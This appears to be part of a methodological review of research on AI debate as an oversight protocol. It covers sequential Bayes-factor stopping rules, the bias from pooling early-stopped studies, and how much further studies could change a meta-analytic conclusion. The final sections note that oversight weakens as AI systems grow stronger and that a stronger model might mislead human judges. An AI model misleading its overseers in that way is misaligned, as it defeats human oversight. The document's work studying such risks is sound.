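A sequential design lets researchers look at the data as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. With ordinary p-values, repeated looks produce too many false positives unless the analysis corrects for the repetition. In a Bayesian design, researchers instead set a target strength of evidence in advance. *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* gives the example of collecting data until the Bayes factor is above 6 or below 1/6.

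Sequential testing can save a lot of data. In simulations, Schönbrodt and colleagues found that sequential designs typically needed 50% to 70% fewer participants than the best fixed-size test, without leading to wrong conclusions more often (*Sequential Hypothesis Testing With Bayes Factors*, 2017). But *Bayes factor benefits for clinical psychology* found an average saving of only 12.7% when it simulated replications of published studies. It compared sequential designs with the samples those studies had actually used, and many studies use smaller samples than a well-planned fixed-size test would need. The saving also depends on the thresholds, the prior and the true effect (Stefan, Schönbrodt and colleagues, *Efficiency in sequential testing*, 2022).

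Most researchers also need a maximum sample size, so a study may end without a clear answer. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*, a brain-imaging study with at most 60 people per group, had only a 61% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect before reaching that limit. *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* simulated a design with a limit of 95 people. When there was no effect, 86% of the simulated studies correctly favoured no effect, but only 58% reached the intended Bayes factor of 10.

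For debate, reaching a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of an effect would take about 470 judgments per arm, assuming a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and an observed log odds ratio that stayed at 0.41. If judges were right 75% of the time under both protocols, reaching 6 in favour of no effect would take about 1,500 per arm. Some experiments would stop much earlier by chance.

Pooling experiments that can stop early would tend to overstate the benefit of debate. An experiment is more likely to stop early when chance has exaggerated the effect, and a random-effects average gives the resulting small study almost as much weight as a large one.

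Stopping each study at a chosen precision is safer because that rule depends much less on which protocol is ahead. A standard error of 0.3, for example, corresponds to roughly 24 wrong judgments after debate and 34 after consultancy. The organisers could then keep adding studies until the standard error of the average reaches 0.1, updating their estimate of τ as they go. They would not have to guess at the start whether they needed 10 studies or 34.

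*Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) mentions another common approach, stopping when the posterior probability of an effect is high or low enough. This approach has the same drawback for pooling as stopping at a Bayes factor.

### Could a proposed study change the conclusion?

Before paying for a study, a funder can calculate how far it is likely to move the pooled estimate. The typical size of the move is

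√(old standard error² − new standard error²)

Suppose the funder wants to know whether debate raises accuracy by more than five points on average, from 75% to above 80%. That requires a log odds ratio above 0.29. The current average is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.178, which gives a 76% probability that the true average exceeds this threshold. The funder will act only if new data raise that probability above 95% or lower it below 5%.

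One study with 135 judgments per arm would reduce the standard error from 0.178 to 0.164, so the estimate would typically move by √(0.178² − 0.164²) = 0.07. To reach 95% certainty, the new estimate would have to be at least 0.29 + 1.645 × 0.164 = 0.56. That would take a rise of at least about 0.14, twice the typical move, which has about a 2% chance. The chance that the certainty would fall below 5% is practically zero.

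| Proposed research | New standard error | Typical move | Chance of a firm answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study, 135 judgments per arm | 0.164 | 0.07 | 2% |
| One study, unlimited judges | 0.153 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Six studies in different settings | 0.124 | 0.13 | 28% |
| 18 studies in different settings | 0.087 | 0.16 | 50% |

Even 18 studies would settle the question only half the time, because the true average may be close to the five-point threshold. In that case, adding a second debater would nearly break even, and a wrong decision would do little harm.

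By the same method, one new study is unlikely to overturn the conclusion that debate helps on average. A study with 135 judgments per arm would have to find debate about four points worse than consultancy for the 95% interval to include zero again. The chance of that is 9%, and unlimited judges would raise it only to about 10%. A pilot with 20 judgments per arm has less than a 1% chance of bringing zero back into the interval, because it would need an extreme result, such as 10 correct judgments after debate and 19 after consultancy.

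Pawel and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that a single replication's probability of success has a ceiling no matter how many people take part. The power analyses in the debate studies do not show this ceiling. The one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, assumed a medium-sized effect and calculated how many people the experiment needed to detect it.

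### Questions that more studies cannot answer

More studies like the existing ones can show whether debate beats a 50/50 consultant on average in similar settings, and by roughly how much. They are much less useful for predicting the effect on a particular new task. The standard deviation of that prediction is now 0.35, and 18 more studies in other settings would lower it only to 0.31. A single experiment on the task itself, with 135 judgments per arm, would lower it to 0.23.

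No number of experiments with today's models can show directly how people would judge debates between much stronger models that do not exist yet. Some evidence suggests that oversight will get harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2025 research that compared oversight protocols in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system, but every protocol became less successful as the system grew stronger.

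Researchers could look for the same pattern in people by keeping the questions and the pool of judges fixed and varying only the strength of the debaters. A steady decline across several generations of models would be a useful warning. A flat trend would be less informative, because a stronger model might mislead judges in a way that none of the tested models had found.

Very different tasks raise a similar problem, especially questions whose answers nobody can check. Questions that experts can answer only after months of work would be a closer test than the existing ones, but they would be the most expensive to collect.
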